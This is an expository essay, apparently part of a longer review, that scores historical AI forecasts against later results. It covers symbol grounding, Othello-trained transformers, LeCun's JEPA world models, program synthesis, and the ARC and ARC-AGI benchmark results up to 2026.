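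The Cog project, which began in 1993, built a humanoid torso with two arms and cameras for eyes. Brooks and his colleague Lynn Andrea Stein expected Cog to learn to "think" by building on its bodily experience to do increasingly abstract tasks. By the early 2000s, it could follow faces, reach for things, and learn how objects roll by poking them. It never got to the abstract tasks, so the forecast was wrong. This failure is weak evidence about whether bodies help in general, because Cog had very little experience and computing power by later standards.

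### The octopus and the table

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the argument to language models in 2020. In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and becomes expert at predicting the replies, although it has never seen the islands. It then cuts the cable and starts answering in one person's place. The other person doesn't notice the switch during small talk, but later writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus cannot help, because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

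Bender and Koller defined meaning as a relation between words and something outside language that a speaker wants to communicate. They concluded that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning. The testable part of this claim is that a model trained only on text will fail to give sensible advice about an unfamiliar physical situation. They gave GPT-2, a language model of the time, a message from someone being chased by a bear and asking what to do, and its replies were useless.

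In a January 2022 interview, Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave the example of an object on a table, which moves when you push the table. He believed that no text in the world explains this, so no model trained on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would ever learn it.

LeCun later supported the general point with arithmetic. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he estimates that a four-year-old has received about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, while a language model's training text comes to about 2 × 10¹³ bytes, or 170,000 years of reading. In a version quoted in Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models*, he puts the optic nerve at one megabyte per second instead of 20. The child then receives about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly the same amount as the model's training text, which he now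 puts at 400,000 years of reading. He concludes from both versions that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence. But the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much a learner can get from them, since successive moments of vision are nearly identical. People born blind also acquire rich concepts, including concepts of colour.

### What models trained on text can do

The leading models of 2026 also train on images, so their successes don't show what a model can learn from text alone. GPT-3.5 is better evidence because OpenAI pretrained it only on text. It could answer LeCun's question about the table within about a year of the interview. LeCun's prediction and his reason for it were both wrong. Perhaps nobody had written down the general rule explicitly, but people often write about trays, carts and tablecloths, and a model can learn the rule from what happens in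 those descriptions.

The forecast drawn from the octopus argument was also wrong, because text-only models learned to give sensible advice about sticks and bears. Bender and Koller could fairly answer that their octopus had overheard only two people, whereas a language model has trained on a lot of advice about bears. The story could then still be right about the octopus, but it would not apply to language models. Harnad's easier case, learning a second language from symbols alone, also turned out to be partly possible. In 2017 Alexis Conneau, Guillaume Lample and colleagues matched words across two languages using only separate texts in each, with no dictionary or translated sentences.

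It is harder to say whether a model needs senses to acquire everything in a human concept. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared four models' ratings of about 4,442 words with human ratings from two existing collections, which had 829 and 3,500 participants. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM were trained on text, and GPT-4 and Google's Gemini on text and images. The researchers tested whether a model's ratings resembled one person's ratings as closely as another person's did. The table counts the comparisons in which they found no evidence that the model did worse.

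| Kind of question | Example | GPT-4 | All four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not about a particular sense or movement | How exciting is "flower"? | 7 of 7 | 16 of 28 |
| Senses | How much do you experience "flower" by smelling? | 4 of 6 | 4 of 24 |
| Movement | How much do you experience "flower" through actions of the torso? | 2 of 5 | 2 of 20 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that considerable sensory and motor experience appears essential for some aspects of human concepts. Models trained on images agreed more closely with people on questions related to vision. A question's link to vision accounted for 70% of the variation in how much GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5, and 26% in how much Gemini improved on PaLM.

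The results for GPT-4 make this conclusion less secure. Although GPT-4 had no hands, its ratings for touch and for hand and arm actions were closer to a typical person's than two people's ratings were to each other. Images may have helped, but GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways, and the researchers acknowledge they could not isolate the effect. *Testing Causal Models of Word Meaning in GPT-3 and -4* (2023) has the same problem. It examined how the meaning of a word for an object depends on the object's form, use and history, and found the expected causal structure in GPT-4 but not in GPT-3.

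The ratings may also be a poor test of whether a model has a concept. The models had to estimate how people experience things, and a person could be bad at this and still have the concept of a flower. The models did not do detectably worse on concrete words than on abstract ones. They had difficulty with questions about the senses, whether the word was concrete or abstract. The claim that a machine needs senses for useful everyday concepts is therefore wrong as a claim about behaviour. Whether it needs them to match people on every feature of those concepts is still undecided, because all four models are old.

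### Colours, directions and Othello

A model could give good answers without any internal structure that resembles the world. In 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues looked for such structure using colour. They placed common one-word colour terms in a colour space where distance reflects how different two colours look to people. They then checked whether language models trained on text, such as BERT, arranged their internal vectors for those words similarly. The two arrangements corresponded significantly, and more closely for warm colours than for cool ones. Part of that difference came from how people use the words, for instance in fixed phrases.

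In 2022 Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested whether a model could connect such a structure to something outside ordinary text. They gave models a few small grids of 0s, each with a 1 marking a position and a label such as "left". The models then had to label new grids, some of which needed related words missing from the examples, such as "right". The researchers did the same with compass directions and with colours written as numerical codes. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, generalised to some of the missing words, while much smaller models mostly failed. It could still do this when the researchers rotated the whole space, which changed every direction but preserved the relations between them. When they assigned the words at random, its performance collapsed. The model had evidently learned how the directions relate to one another, and could use a few examples to work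 out the rest.

The best-known evidence comes from the board game Othello, in which players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and turn over the opponent's discs they trap. Kenneth Li and colleagues reported in 2023 that they had trained a small transformer on lists of moves, such as "E3, D3, C4", which were its only information about the rules or the board. After training on 20 million randomly generated games, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. They trained another network without a quarter of the possible openings, and it still almost never predicted an illegal move in games that began with them, so memory alone could not explain the result.

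They then trained a second, small network, called a probe, to read the state of each square from the first network's internal activity. The probe made errors on 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% when it read a network with random connections. To test whether the first network used this information, the researchers altered its activity to represent a board with one disc changed. Its predicted moves then fitted the altered board, averaging 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the alteration. This worked even for boards that could never occur in a real game.

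One early objection was that the probe might be computing some of the information itself, because simpler linear probes had failed. Neel Nanda and colleagues answered this later in 2023 by showing that the network recorded squares as belonging to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Linear probes could read this very accurately.

Other criticisms are more serious. In 2024 a group of researchers argued that the network computes its board from a large collection of narrow rules, each covering only certain squares and situations. That same year, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a similar network on taxi routes in Manhattan. It gave valid directions nearly 100% of the time, but the street map implied by its answers contained streets that do not exist, and closing 1% of the real streets cut its accuracy to 67%. In 2025 Vafa's group found that networks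 trained on Othello tended to treat two boards as alike if they allowed the same next moves.

These experiments refute the claim that training on strings of symbols can never produce an internal model of what the symbols describe. But such a model may be patchy and record only what helps predict the next symbol. Othello is also an unusually favourable case, because the list of moves completely determines the position on the board. Text about a real place, such as a kitchen, always leaves some details unspecified.

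### Whether the words mean anything to the machine

This leaves Harnad's original question, which was about meaning, unsettled. A model that represents north as opposite south, with east a quarter turn away, has the relations right, but those relations don't indicate which way north is. Patel and Pavlick's examples supplied that connection, and Bender and Koller could say that the examples were grounding. Someone who thinks a word's meaning consists mainly of its relations to other words would reply that the model already had most of the concept.

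Researchers still disagree about grounding. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still teaches that text is ungrounded, just as symbols are. *The Vector Grounding Problem* argues that a machine's words can refer to the world if its internal states have been selected for tracking the world. It says that neither a body nor extra senses are necessary or sufficient for this. If meaning requires contact with the world by definition, Harnad's claims and Bender and Koller's are too vague to score as predictions, for the same reason as Searle's and Smith's, though they may still be good philosophy.

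### LeCun's alternative

LeCun's own proposal can be tested, because he described what to build. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) sets out six modules, and LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, developed the plan at length. The modules would work together as follows:

1. A configurator prepares the other modules for the task.
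2. A perception module estimates the current state of the world from the sensors.
3. An actor proposes a sequence of actions.
4. A world model predicts the states that would follow.
5. A cost module gives those states a single number for discomfort. One part of it is fixed by the designers, which LeCun also regards as making the system safer, and another part learns to predict future discomfort.
6. The actor adjusts the sequence to lower the predicted cost, carries out the first action, and starts again. A short-term memory keeps track of states and costs throughout.

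The world model is the most difficult part. A network that predicts video pixel by pixel has to generate details that can't be predicted and hardly matter, such as the position of every leaf beside a road. LeCun's joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts an abstract summary instead. One encoder turns a piece of video x into a vector sₓ, another turns the piece that follows, y, into s_y, and a predictor estimates s_y from sₓ. An extra variable z can represent whatever x leaves open, such as whether a car will stop at a junction.

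If training rewarded only accurate prediction, the encoders could cheat by producing the same vector for every video. One remedy, called VICReg, adds two penalties to the prediction error. The first applies to each number in the vector whose standard deviation across different videos falls below a threshold:

penalty = max(0, 1 − standard deviation)

If every video produces the same vector, the standard deviation is 0 and each number receives the full penalty of 1. The second penalty discourages duplication among the numbers. LeCun hoped to stack such systems, so that an upper level could predict that a cook will make crêpes and a lower level could predict how the cook's hands will move.

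Researchers at Meta have tested parts of this plan. In early 2025 a group that included LeCun showed a video version, V-JEPA, pairs of clips. One clip in each pair was physically impossible, for example because an object vanished behind a screen. On a test set called IntPhys, V-JEPA's prediction error was higher for the impossible clip in 98% of pairs. Systems that predicted pixels did little better than chance, and so did the models the group tested that took video and answered in words. V-JEPA's advantage was much smaller on two other test sets.

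Researchers trained its successor, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of video. They then used under 62 hours of robot recordings to train a predictor of what happens when a robot arm moves. To plan, the system searched for actions whose predicted result was close to its summary of a picture of the goal. In two laboratories that did not appear in its training data, it picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of attempts, and did the same with a box in 65%. Octo, an earlier robot model, succeeded in 15% of attempts with the cup and 10% with the box. V-JEPA 2 was given pictures of the intermediate stages as well as the final goal, so it did not have to work out the stages.

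These results support predicting summaries rather than pixels, but they do not test the whole architecture. The robot system had no configurator or learned critic, and it avoided the cheating problem by a different method from VICReg. The results also do not show that the design learns as efficiently as a child. LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, and V-JEPA 2 was trained on over 60 times as many hours of video.

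LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and founded AMI Labs to build world models. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) put the company's funding at $1.03 billion and described new papers from his circle as supporting the JEPA training target while showing that current models remain brittle. Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026) reported that he was still calling language models a dead end in July 2026. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026) reported that by September, AMI and its competitors were disclosing little about their progress. The claim that LeCun's architecture will be sufficient for human-level intelligence therefore remains undecided. His claim that text alone will never be enough is also undecided, and may stay that way because the leading companies no longer train only on text.

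### Robots and physical reasoning

Han and colleagues found that language models do fairly well on physical problems described in words. Models have had more trouble with video. In June 2025 Meta published IntPhys 2, a more difficult set of possible and impossible scenes. People were nearly always right, while most of the models tested, including some that predict video and some built on language models, scored close to chance. Newer models may do better, but the gap suggests that a system can learn a rule such as "objects do not vanish" from text and still fail to apply it to video.

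Dissatisfaction with language models has also drawn money and researchers into robotics. ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) describes world models as the next frontier for computer scientists who see too many limitations in chatbots. Yet some of the most successful robot systems started from language models. Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023) was trained on text and images from the web and then on recordings of robots. It succeeded in 62% of tests in unfamiliar conditions, compared with 32% for its predecessor, which lacked the web training. When asked for something to use as an improvised hammer, it picked up a rock, although the robot recordings had not taught it that rocks can serve as hammers.

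RT-2 reversed the order that Harnad and Brooks had expected. It learned much of what it knew about hammers from words and pictures, and only afterwards learned to move an arm, for which it still needed the robot recordings. It is not yet known how much physical skill a robot can acquire this way, and how much it must learn by predicting video or handling things.

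## Searching for programs with help from neural networks

Video predictors and language models need enormous amounts of data, but people can often learn a concept from one or two examples. Someone who sees a single character from an unfamiliar alphabet can usually recognise it in another person's handwriting and write a passable copy. Many neuro-symbolic researchers explained this by supposing that a concept is something like a short program, and that learning it means finding a program that accounts for the examples. They predicted that machines would learn concepts best in the same way, with a neural network to guide the search.

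### How the search works

Suppose a designer wants a machine to solve puzzles made of coloured grids. In each example, the first grid contains several grey shapes, and in the second grid the largest shape has turned red. The designer supplies a small programming language with 30 operations, such as finding the shapes, picking the largest, picking the leftmost, and colouring something red. Program synthesis then goes like this:

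1. The machine generates programs by chaining operations together.
2. It runs each program on the first grid of every example, and discards the program if the result differs from the second grid.
3. If several programs survive, it prefers the shortest.
4. It runs the chosen program on a new grid.

The preference for short programs follows from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a program in the light of the examples:

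P(program | examples) ∝ P(examples | program) × P(program)

If all 30 operations are equally likely at each step, every extra operation makes a program 30 times less probable before the machine has seen any examples. The rule "find the shapes, pick the largest, colour it red" has three operations, so a five-operation rule that fits the examples just as well is 900 times less probable.

The search is difficult because the number of candidates grows so quickly, from 27,000 programs with three operations to about 656 billion with eight. A neural network can estimate from the examples which operations are likely to be useful. If it narrowed the choice to three at every step, only 6,561 of the eight-operation programs would be left to try. DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, also improved its own language by saving useful pieces of successful programs as new operations,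 which made later programs shorter and easier to find. It trained its network both on problems it had solved and on problems it had made up.

### Six designs under one name

Guided program search is one of the designs that people call neuro-symbolic. In a 2020 lecture, the computer scientist Henry Kautz sorted these designs into six types.

| How the parts fit together | Example |
|---|---|
| Symbols go into a network and symbols come out | A language model that turns words into vectors and back into words |
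| A symbolic program calls a network | AlphaGo, whose search program asks a network which moves in Go look promising |
| A network hands its results to a symbolic program | A network lists the objects in a picture, and a program reasons about the list |
| Symbolic knowledge shapes the training | A network learns from equations that an algebra program has already solved |
| The network's representations have a symbolic structure | Smolensky's tensor products |
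| A network calls a symbolic reasoner when it needs one | A language model that writes and runs code |

Kautz thought the design in the last row had the most potential. The design in the top row covers every ordinary language model, so a forecast that "neuro-symbolic systems" will succeed is too vague to score unless the forecaster names the design. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe the label as intentionally broad.

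### Learning a character from one drawing

The best-known demonstration of concepts as programs came in 2015 from Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum. They had collected 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, each drawn by 20 people, in a dataset called Omniglot. Their method, Bayesian program learning, treats a character as a program for drawing it. Given one picture of a character that looks like a capital T, it works roughly as follows:

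1. It thins the ink to narrow lines and lists ways in which a pen could have drawn them, such as a bar and then an upright, or three short strokes that meet at the top.
2. It writes each possibility as a program that gives the strokes, the smaller movements within each stroke, and the places where strokes join.
3. It scores the programs by how well they fit the picture and how plausible they are as handwriting. It has learned what is plausible from 30 other alphabets.
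4. To judge whether a new picture shows the same character, it adjusts the best programs to the new picture and calculates how well they explain it.
5. To write the character again, it reruns a program with slightly different movements.

In one test, people and machines were shown a new character once and had to find it among 20 characters from the same alphabet. People made errors 4.5% of the time, the program-learning method 3.3%, and the best neural network in the comparison 8.0%. Judges who tried to tell the program-learning method's drawings from people's were right 52% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%.

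The comparison somewhat favoured the program-learning method, which had learned from recordings of pen movements, while the networks had only pictures. The method used no neural network for guidance. Its creators built in the assumption that characters consist of strokes, which is true of handwriting but doesn't help with learning concepts such as "bird" or "inside".

In a 2019 progress report, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum reviewed progress since then on the five tasks they had set, which included drawing new examples and inventing new characters in the style of an alphabet. They found that researchers had made notable progress in recognising a character from one example, but had also switched to easier versions of the test, for instance by mixing characters from different alphabets. There had been less progress on the other four tasks, and Lake and his colleagues judged that the newer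 methods were still far from learning concepts as people do.

Their claim that learning programs would be sufficient was right for handwriting. They also hoped the approach would extend to other concepts, such as spoken words and gestures. Machines did come to learn many new concepts from a few examples, but the usual method became a large general-purpose network given the examples in its prompt. The broader hope therefore scores "right outcome by another route".

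### Chollet's puzzles

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, proposed a more general test in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because designers can achieve almost any level of skill by adding training data or built-in knowledge. He suggested measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it has had. A fair test would rely only on knowledge nearly everyone has, allow very little practice, and never repeat a task.

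Chollet wrote 1,000 puzzles to meet these conditions and called them the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. They use grids of up to 30 × 30 cells in ten colours, a format that ConceptARC later copied. The puzzle with the largest grey shape would be an easy ARC puzzle. Each puzzle has a different rule, and all the rules draw on core knowledge.

In the same paper, Chollet wrote that ARC did not seem within reach of any existing machine-learning technique, including deep learning. He suggested program synthesis as a more promising approach. In June 2024, when he and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched a contest with over $1 million in prizes, he argued that making language models larger gave them more memorised skills but not the ability to deal with something new. He expected the solution to combine deep learning with a search for programs.

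### From 5% to 87.5%

Early results favoured Chollet. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by brute-force search over hand-written operations. GPT-3 scored 0%, GPT-4 scored close to 0%, and GPT-4o reached 5% in 2024.

Good evidence that programs helped appeared the same year. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had GPT-4o write about 8,000 Python programs for each puzzle, and kept those that turned the first grid of each example into the second. This method solved about half of a set of public puzzles. GPT-4o alone solved 9% of the public evaluation puzzles, according to ARC Prize, which runs the contest. Since the model was the same, most of the improvement must have come from generating and testing programs.

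In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on 100 unpublished puzzles, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. Chollet's analysis for ARC Prize, *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), puts the cost at $26 a puzzle for the lower score and $4,560 for the higher one, while a person would do a puzzle for about $5. OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on three quarters of the public training puzzles. That is a fair use of training puzzles, but it means the format was not new to o3.

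Chollet immediately accepted the result and called it a genuine breakthrough. He also saw it as a success for his own idea, because he thought o3 searches through possible chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it answers. In his view, each chain is a kind of program in ordinary language. He acknowledged two differences from the program search he had meant. A machine cannot execute a chain of thought directly and check the result, so another model has to judge it. He also thought that o3 depended on examples of reasoning written by people.

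Chollet had no inside knowledge of o3 and presented this as speculation. Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, described its predecessor o1 as just a language model trained with reinforcement learning (training by reward for good results), and said that o3 took this further. A month later the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1-Zero, a model that learned to write long chains of reasoning without any human examples of them. DeepSeek also reported that it had little success adding a separate tree search, as in AlphaGo. Such a model can explore alternatives and backtrack from mistakes, which is search in a loose sense. But if every chain of reasoning counts as a program, almost any successful solver would seem to confirm the theory.

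Chollet also wrote that o3 proves "architecture is everything", using "architecture" to mean the whole method. According to McAleese, the large change was in the training and in the computation used for each answer, and nothing suggests that o3's fixed design differed much from GPT-4o's.

Chollet has so far been right that more pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text) would not be enough to solve the 2019 puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation reports that as of March 2026, even the latest models without extra reasoning did poorly on them. The broader claim that people often took from his, that language models would never solve such puzzles, is wrong.

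### The second version

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. The puzzles still used grids, but each combined several rules, so people took about five minutes to solve one instead of 30 seconds. Chollet had guessed from early tests that o3 might score under 30% even with a lot of computation. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April scored about 3%. By December 2025, GPT-5.2 had passed 50%.

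Contest entrants had far less computing power and no internet access. The 2025 winner, a team from the chip company NVIDIA, scored 24%. It trained a small language model on artificial puzzles, then trained it further on the examples in each test puzzle. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% in the 2026 contest. Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25% and, according to *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (EconoTimes, 2026), won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize.

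At least one of the strongest entries came close to what Chollet had recommended. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system in which several copies of an openly available language model separately write and test programs for a puzzle. Another copy then inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The system scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard. So a network that writes executable programs can be enough to solve most of these puzzles, though Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices together.

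High scores on the first two versions of ARC may overstate how well models adapt to new problems. A company can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning, millions of times. The ARC Prize Foundation believes this has happened, by accident or on purpose. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 referred to the number 6 as magenta, which is its colour in ARC, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours.

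### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid in 16 colours and can press a few keys or select a cell. The player gets no instructions on what the keys do or how to win. Each game has several levels, and later levels require the player to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs. For each level it is

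score = (h / a)²

where h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the machine used. If people need 10 actions and the machine needs 100, it gets 1%. There is a limit on the extra credit for beating people. Later levels also count for more, so in a game with five levels, completing the first three at the human rate earns (1 + 2 + 3) / 15, or 40%. A score of 100% is well above what most people would get. From the game logs, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

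The leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5% at launch. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recordings and reasoning traces from two slightly later models, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The models often identified what an action did but failed to derive a general rule from it. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 worked out that one key rotated a container and another poured paint, but never combined the two actions to paint the target picture. In another, it finished the first level in 37 actions despite wrongly inferring that a click teleported its character. As with the ConceptARC puzzles, the correct result hid a mistaken rule, and the same mistake ruined the model's play on the next level.

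### What the harness changed

Part of the problem was the harness, the software that connected the models to the games. OpenAI's engineers noticed that the official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and the short notes it had attached to them, but not the reasoning behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised old material instead of losing it. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

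The Decoder reported that Chollet agreed such settings were fair if they were available to every customer and not made for the test. It also reported a score of 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, about four times the previous record.

In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), ARC Prize reported results with both kinds of harness on games it keeps unpublished. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it writes, and 99.9% with a harness that preserved its reasoning and summarised long records. The newer scores in the table come from Faisal.

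| Model | Reported | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | Not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | Not given |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | Not given |

The two columns measure different abilities. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness because it treats all models alike, and because they think a future general intelligence should cope with its conditions. But the human testers did not have to forget their own reasoning after every move. The 99.9% is better evidence of whether a machine can work out unfamiliar rules, because the 62.7% also depends on how well the model can write down everything it will need later.

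Memory affected Astra's scores more than the setting for how much to reason. With the Standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on that setting. With its reasoning preserved, they ranged from 96.7%, at the setting for no extra reasoning, to 99.9%. The run with no extra reasoning cost more than the one at the maximum setting, so Astra was not solving the games cheaply.

These results also refuted ARC Prize's own expectation. Before the launch, its staff had thought that people would continue to need fewer actions than machines, because a machine that solved a game would still need much more exploration. At its maximum reasoning setting, with reasoning preserved, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize published the failed expectation alongside the result. A comment in the online discussion *GPT-6 Astra*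 quotes Chollet, ARC's creator, as having expected the games to last about a year, depending on how much companies targeted them. They lasted six months, compared with five years for the 2019 puzzles.

### Whose symbols?

ARC Prize drew attention to the notes that Astra wrote as it played, in a compact shorthand it made up for each game. In a game with adjustable arms, for example, it wrote the plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where the first number in each step identifies an arm by its colour. Other notes recorded where objects were, which way they faced, and which cell to click for each operation. ARC Prize calls the result a symbolic world model.

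Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, found this "extraordinarily vindicating" after campaigning for nearly a decade for symbolic or neuro-symbolic world models. Nine months earlier, Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) had reported his view that language models would probably never bring the revolution their developers promised. He called his reaction to Astra very tentative, said that no outsider knew how robust the ability was or how the system worked, and wanted to see Astra try the tasks in his bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage.

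Whether the claim is justified depends on whether Astra has machinery for handling symbols built into its design or only writes symbols in its notes. Marcus, like Fodor and Pylyshyn, had long argued that a mind needs such machinery, and in a 2020 paper, *The Next Decade in AI*, he called for a hybrid architecture that combines it with learning. OpenAI has not published Astra's design, so outsiders can't rule out that it contains such machinery. But the notes aren't evidence that it does, since an ordinary language model can also write notes.

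The neuro-symbolic camp has a strong case when the symbols are in external tools. Kautz had considered networks that call a symbolic reasoner the most promising design, and Lenat and Marcus had proposed in 2023 to connect a language model to Cyc. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) had models write the rules of each game as a program, check its predictions against what happened, and use the program to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games this way, compared with 13.3% in the official harness and 38.3% with its reasoning preserved.

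Some of that gain came from running the model again with more reasoning on games where it had scored below 80 and keeping the better result. A harness developed on known games also may not help on others. The ARC Prize Foundation describes one that raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another. Still, the improvement is too large for these effects to explain most of it. Programs made a weaker model much better at these games, but they were not necessary, because two months later Astra reached 99.9% on unpublished games without a code interpreter. When ARC Prize gave Astra a code interpreter in a separate test, Astra wrote its own tools, including a maze solver, to which it added modules for combat and moving guards.

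Astra's shorthand belongs to another category, symbols that a trained network writes for itself. Marcus can fairly claim to have said that capable systems would need explicit models of this sort. But the idea that a network could get them by writing them down comes from David Rumelhart, Paul Smolensky, James McClelland and Geoffrey Hinton, all leading connectionists. In 1986 they suggested that people do long multiplication by writing symbols on paper and responding to what they see there. In their view, a brain made of networks could do formal reasoning this way without having symbols built in. They made no forecast about machines, but their account fits Astra's notes better than a hybrid architecture does.

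It is also unclear how much the shorthand contributes. In the Standard harness the model keeps only what it writes down, so a dense notation is useful. But it scored much higher when it could also keep its private reasoning, and nobody outside OpenAI has seen whether that reasoning is symbolic. An experimenter could test the shorthand's role by changing one number in the notes and checking whether the next moves change to match, as researchers did with the Othello network, but ARC Prize has published no such test.

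More people can claim to have predicted the usefulness of search at test time than any other development. Newell and Simon's second hypothesis in their 1976 paper was that symbol systems solve problems by searching. Chollet had recommended searching for programs since 2019. Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, a favourite of the scaling camp, named search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with more computing power. All of them were right that search would help. Chollet was more specific than the others about ARC, and his proposal to have a network guide a search through executable programs has worked there. It is not yet clear whether this is the best path to general intelligence, as he claimed, because the leading models mostly reason in ordinary language and run code only when it helps.

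The modular camp predicted none of these, and models seem to have learned enough core knowledge from data. Many in the scaling camp expected a general-purpose network to learn whatever it needed. That expectation is compatible with the notes but did not predict them.

Marcus expected capable systems to build explicit symbolic models, and he was right about Astra in the Standard harness. He also expected that designers would have to build in the machinery for this. That prediction scores "right outcome by another route", unless OpenAI reveals that it built in such machinery.

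### A solver without a neural network

Case and Danger wrote AlexNot (2026), a program with no neural network, to test how much built-in symbols can do by themselves. It starts with hand-written pattern-matchers for core knowledge, which identify operations that might be relevant to a puzzle. It then makes small random changes to a population of programs and keeps those that describe the examples most briefly. A short program with few errors gives the shortest description, so this rule is close to the Bayesian preference for short programs.

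AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Each puzzle took 30 seconds of ordinary processor time, which cost $0.000035. At that rate, the contest's 240 unpublished puzzles would cost less than a cent in total. Case and Danger note that the score is on a par with the top three contest results of 2025, although those came from the private puzzles. ARC Prize had removed from ARC-AGI-2 the puzzles that brute force could solve, but AlexNot's symbolic search still solved some of the rest.

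But small networks are cheap too. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half. It scored 44% on the original puzzles. On ARC-AGI-2 it scored 7%, about half AlexNot's score. Faisal reports that by December 2026 a model with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, had reached 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 contest's public leaderboard.

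Case and Danger do not want AI to go back to symbols alone. When they combined AlexNot with the network that had won in 2025, the combined system scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, which they report was better than either did separately. AlexNot's weakness is that people have to write its pattern-matchers by hand, a problem Lenat would have recognised. This is manageable for coloured grids, where a few kinds of core knowledge cover every puzzle.

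## Scaling up general-purpose neural networks

People have to write AlexNot's pattern-matchers. The scaling camp wants to avoid that work by having a large general-purpose network find the patterns. Frank Rosenblatt promised something similar for the perceptron, a machine with about a thousand units.

### A machine that would form its own concepts

Rosenblatt (1958) described the perceptron in his laboratory's magazine. Light sensors connect at random to a set of association units, which connect to a response unit that chooses between two answers, such as "square" and "circle". An association unit gains strength whenever it is active, and the units for the chosen answer gain it faster. The experimenter trains the machine by showing it a shape and forcing the right answer. Rosenblatt calculated that a machine with 100 association units for each answer, trained on 100 squares and 100 circles,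 would be right 92% of the time on the shapes used in training and 85% on new ones.

He admitted that this machine could learn only the classes somebody imposed on it. Left to itself, it would drift towards giving the same answer to everything. But he also reported a proof that a small change, letting each unit's strength decay at a rate proportional to its size, would fix this. The improved perceptron would sort any environment into meaningful classes without a trainer and so "form its own concepts". He expected to have a working model within a year.

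He was more cautious about how perceptrons would be used. He thought they might eventually translate speech, write abstracts of scientific papers, fly aircraft and describe new environments from a spacecraft, but he said that nobody could evaluate such speculation yet and that practical uses would not come soon. But Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* quotes him as claiming in the same year that engineers could build conscious brains that could copy themselves on an assembly line.

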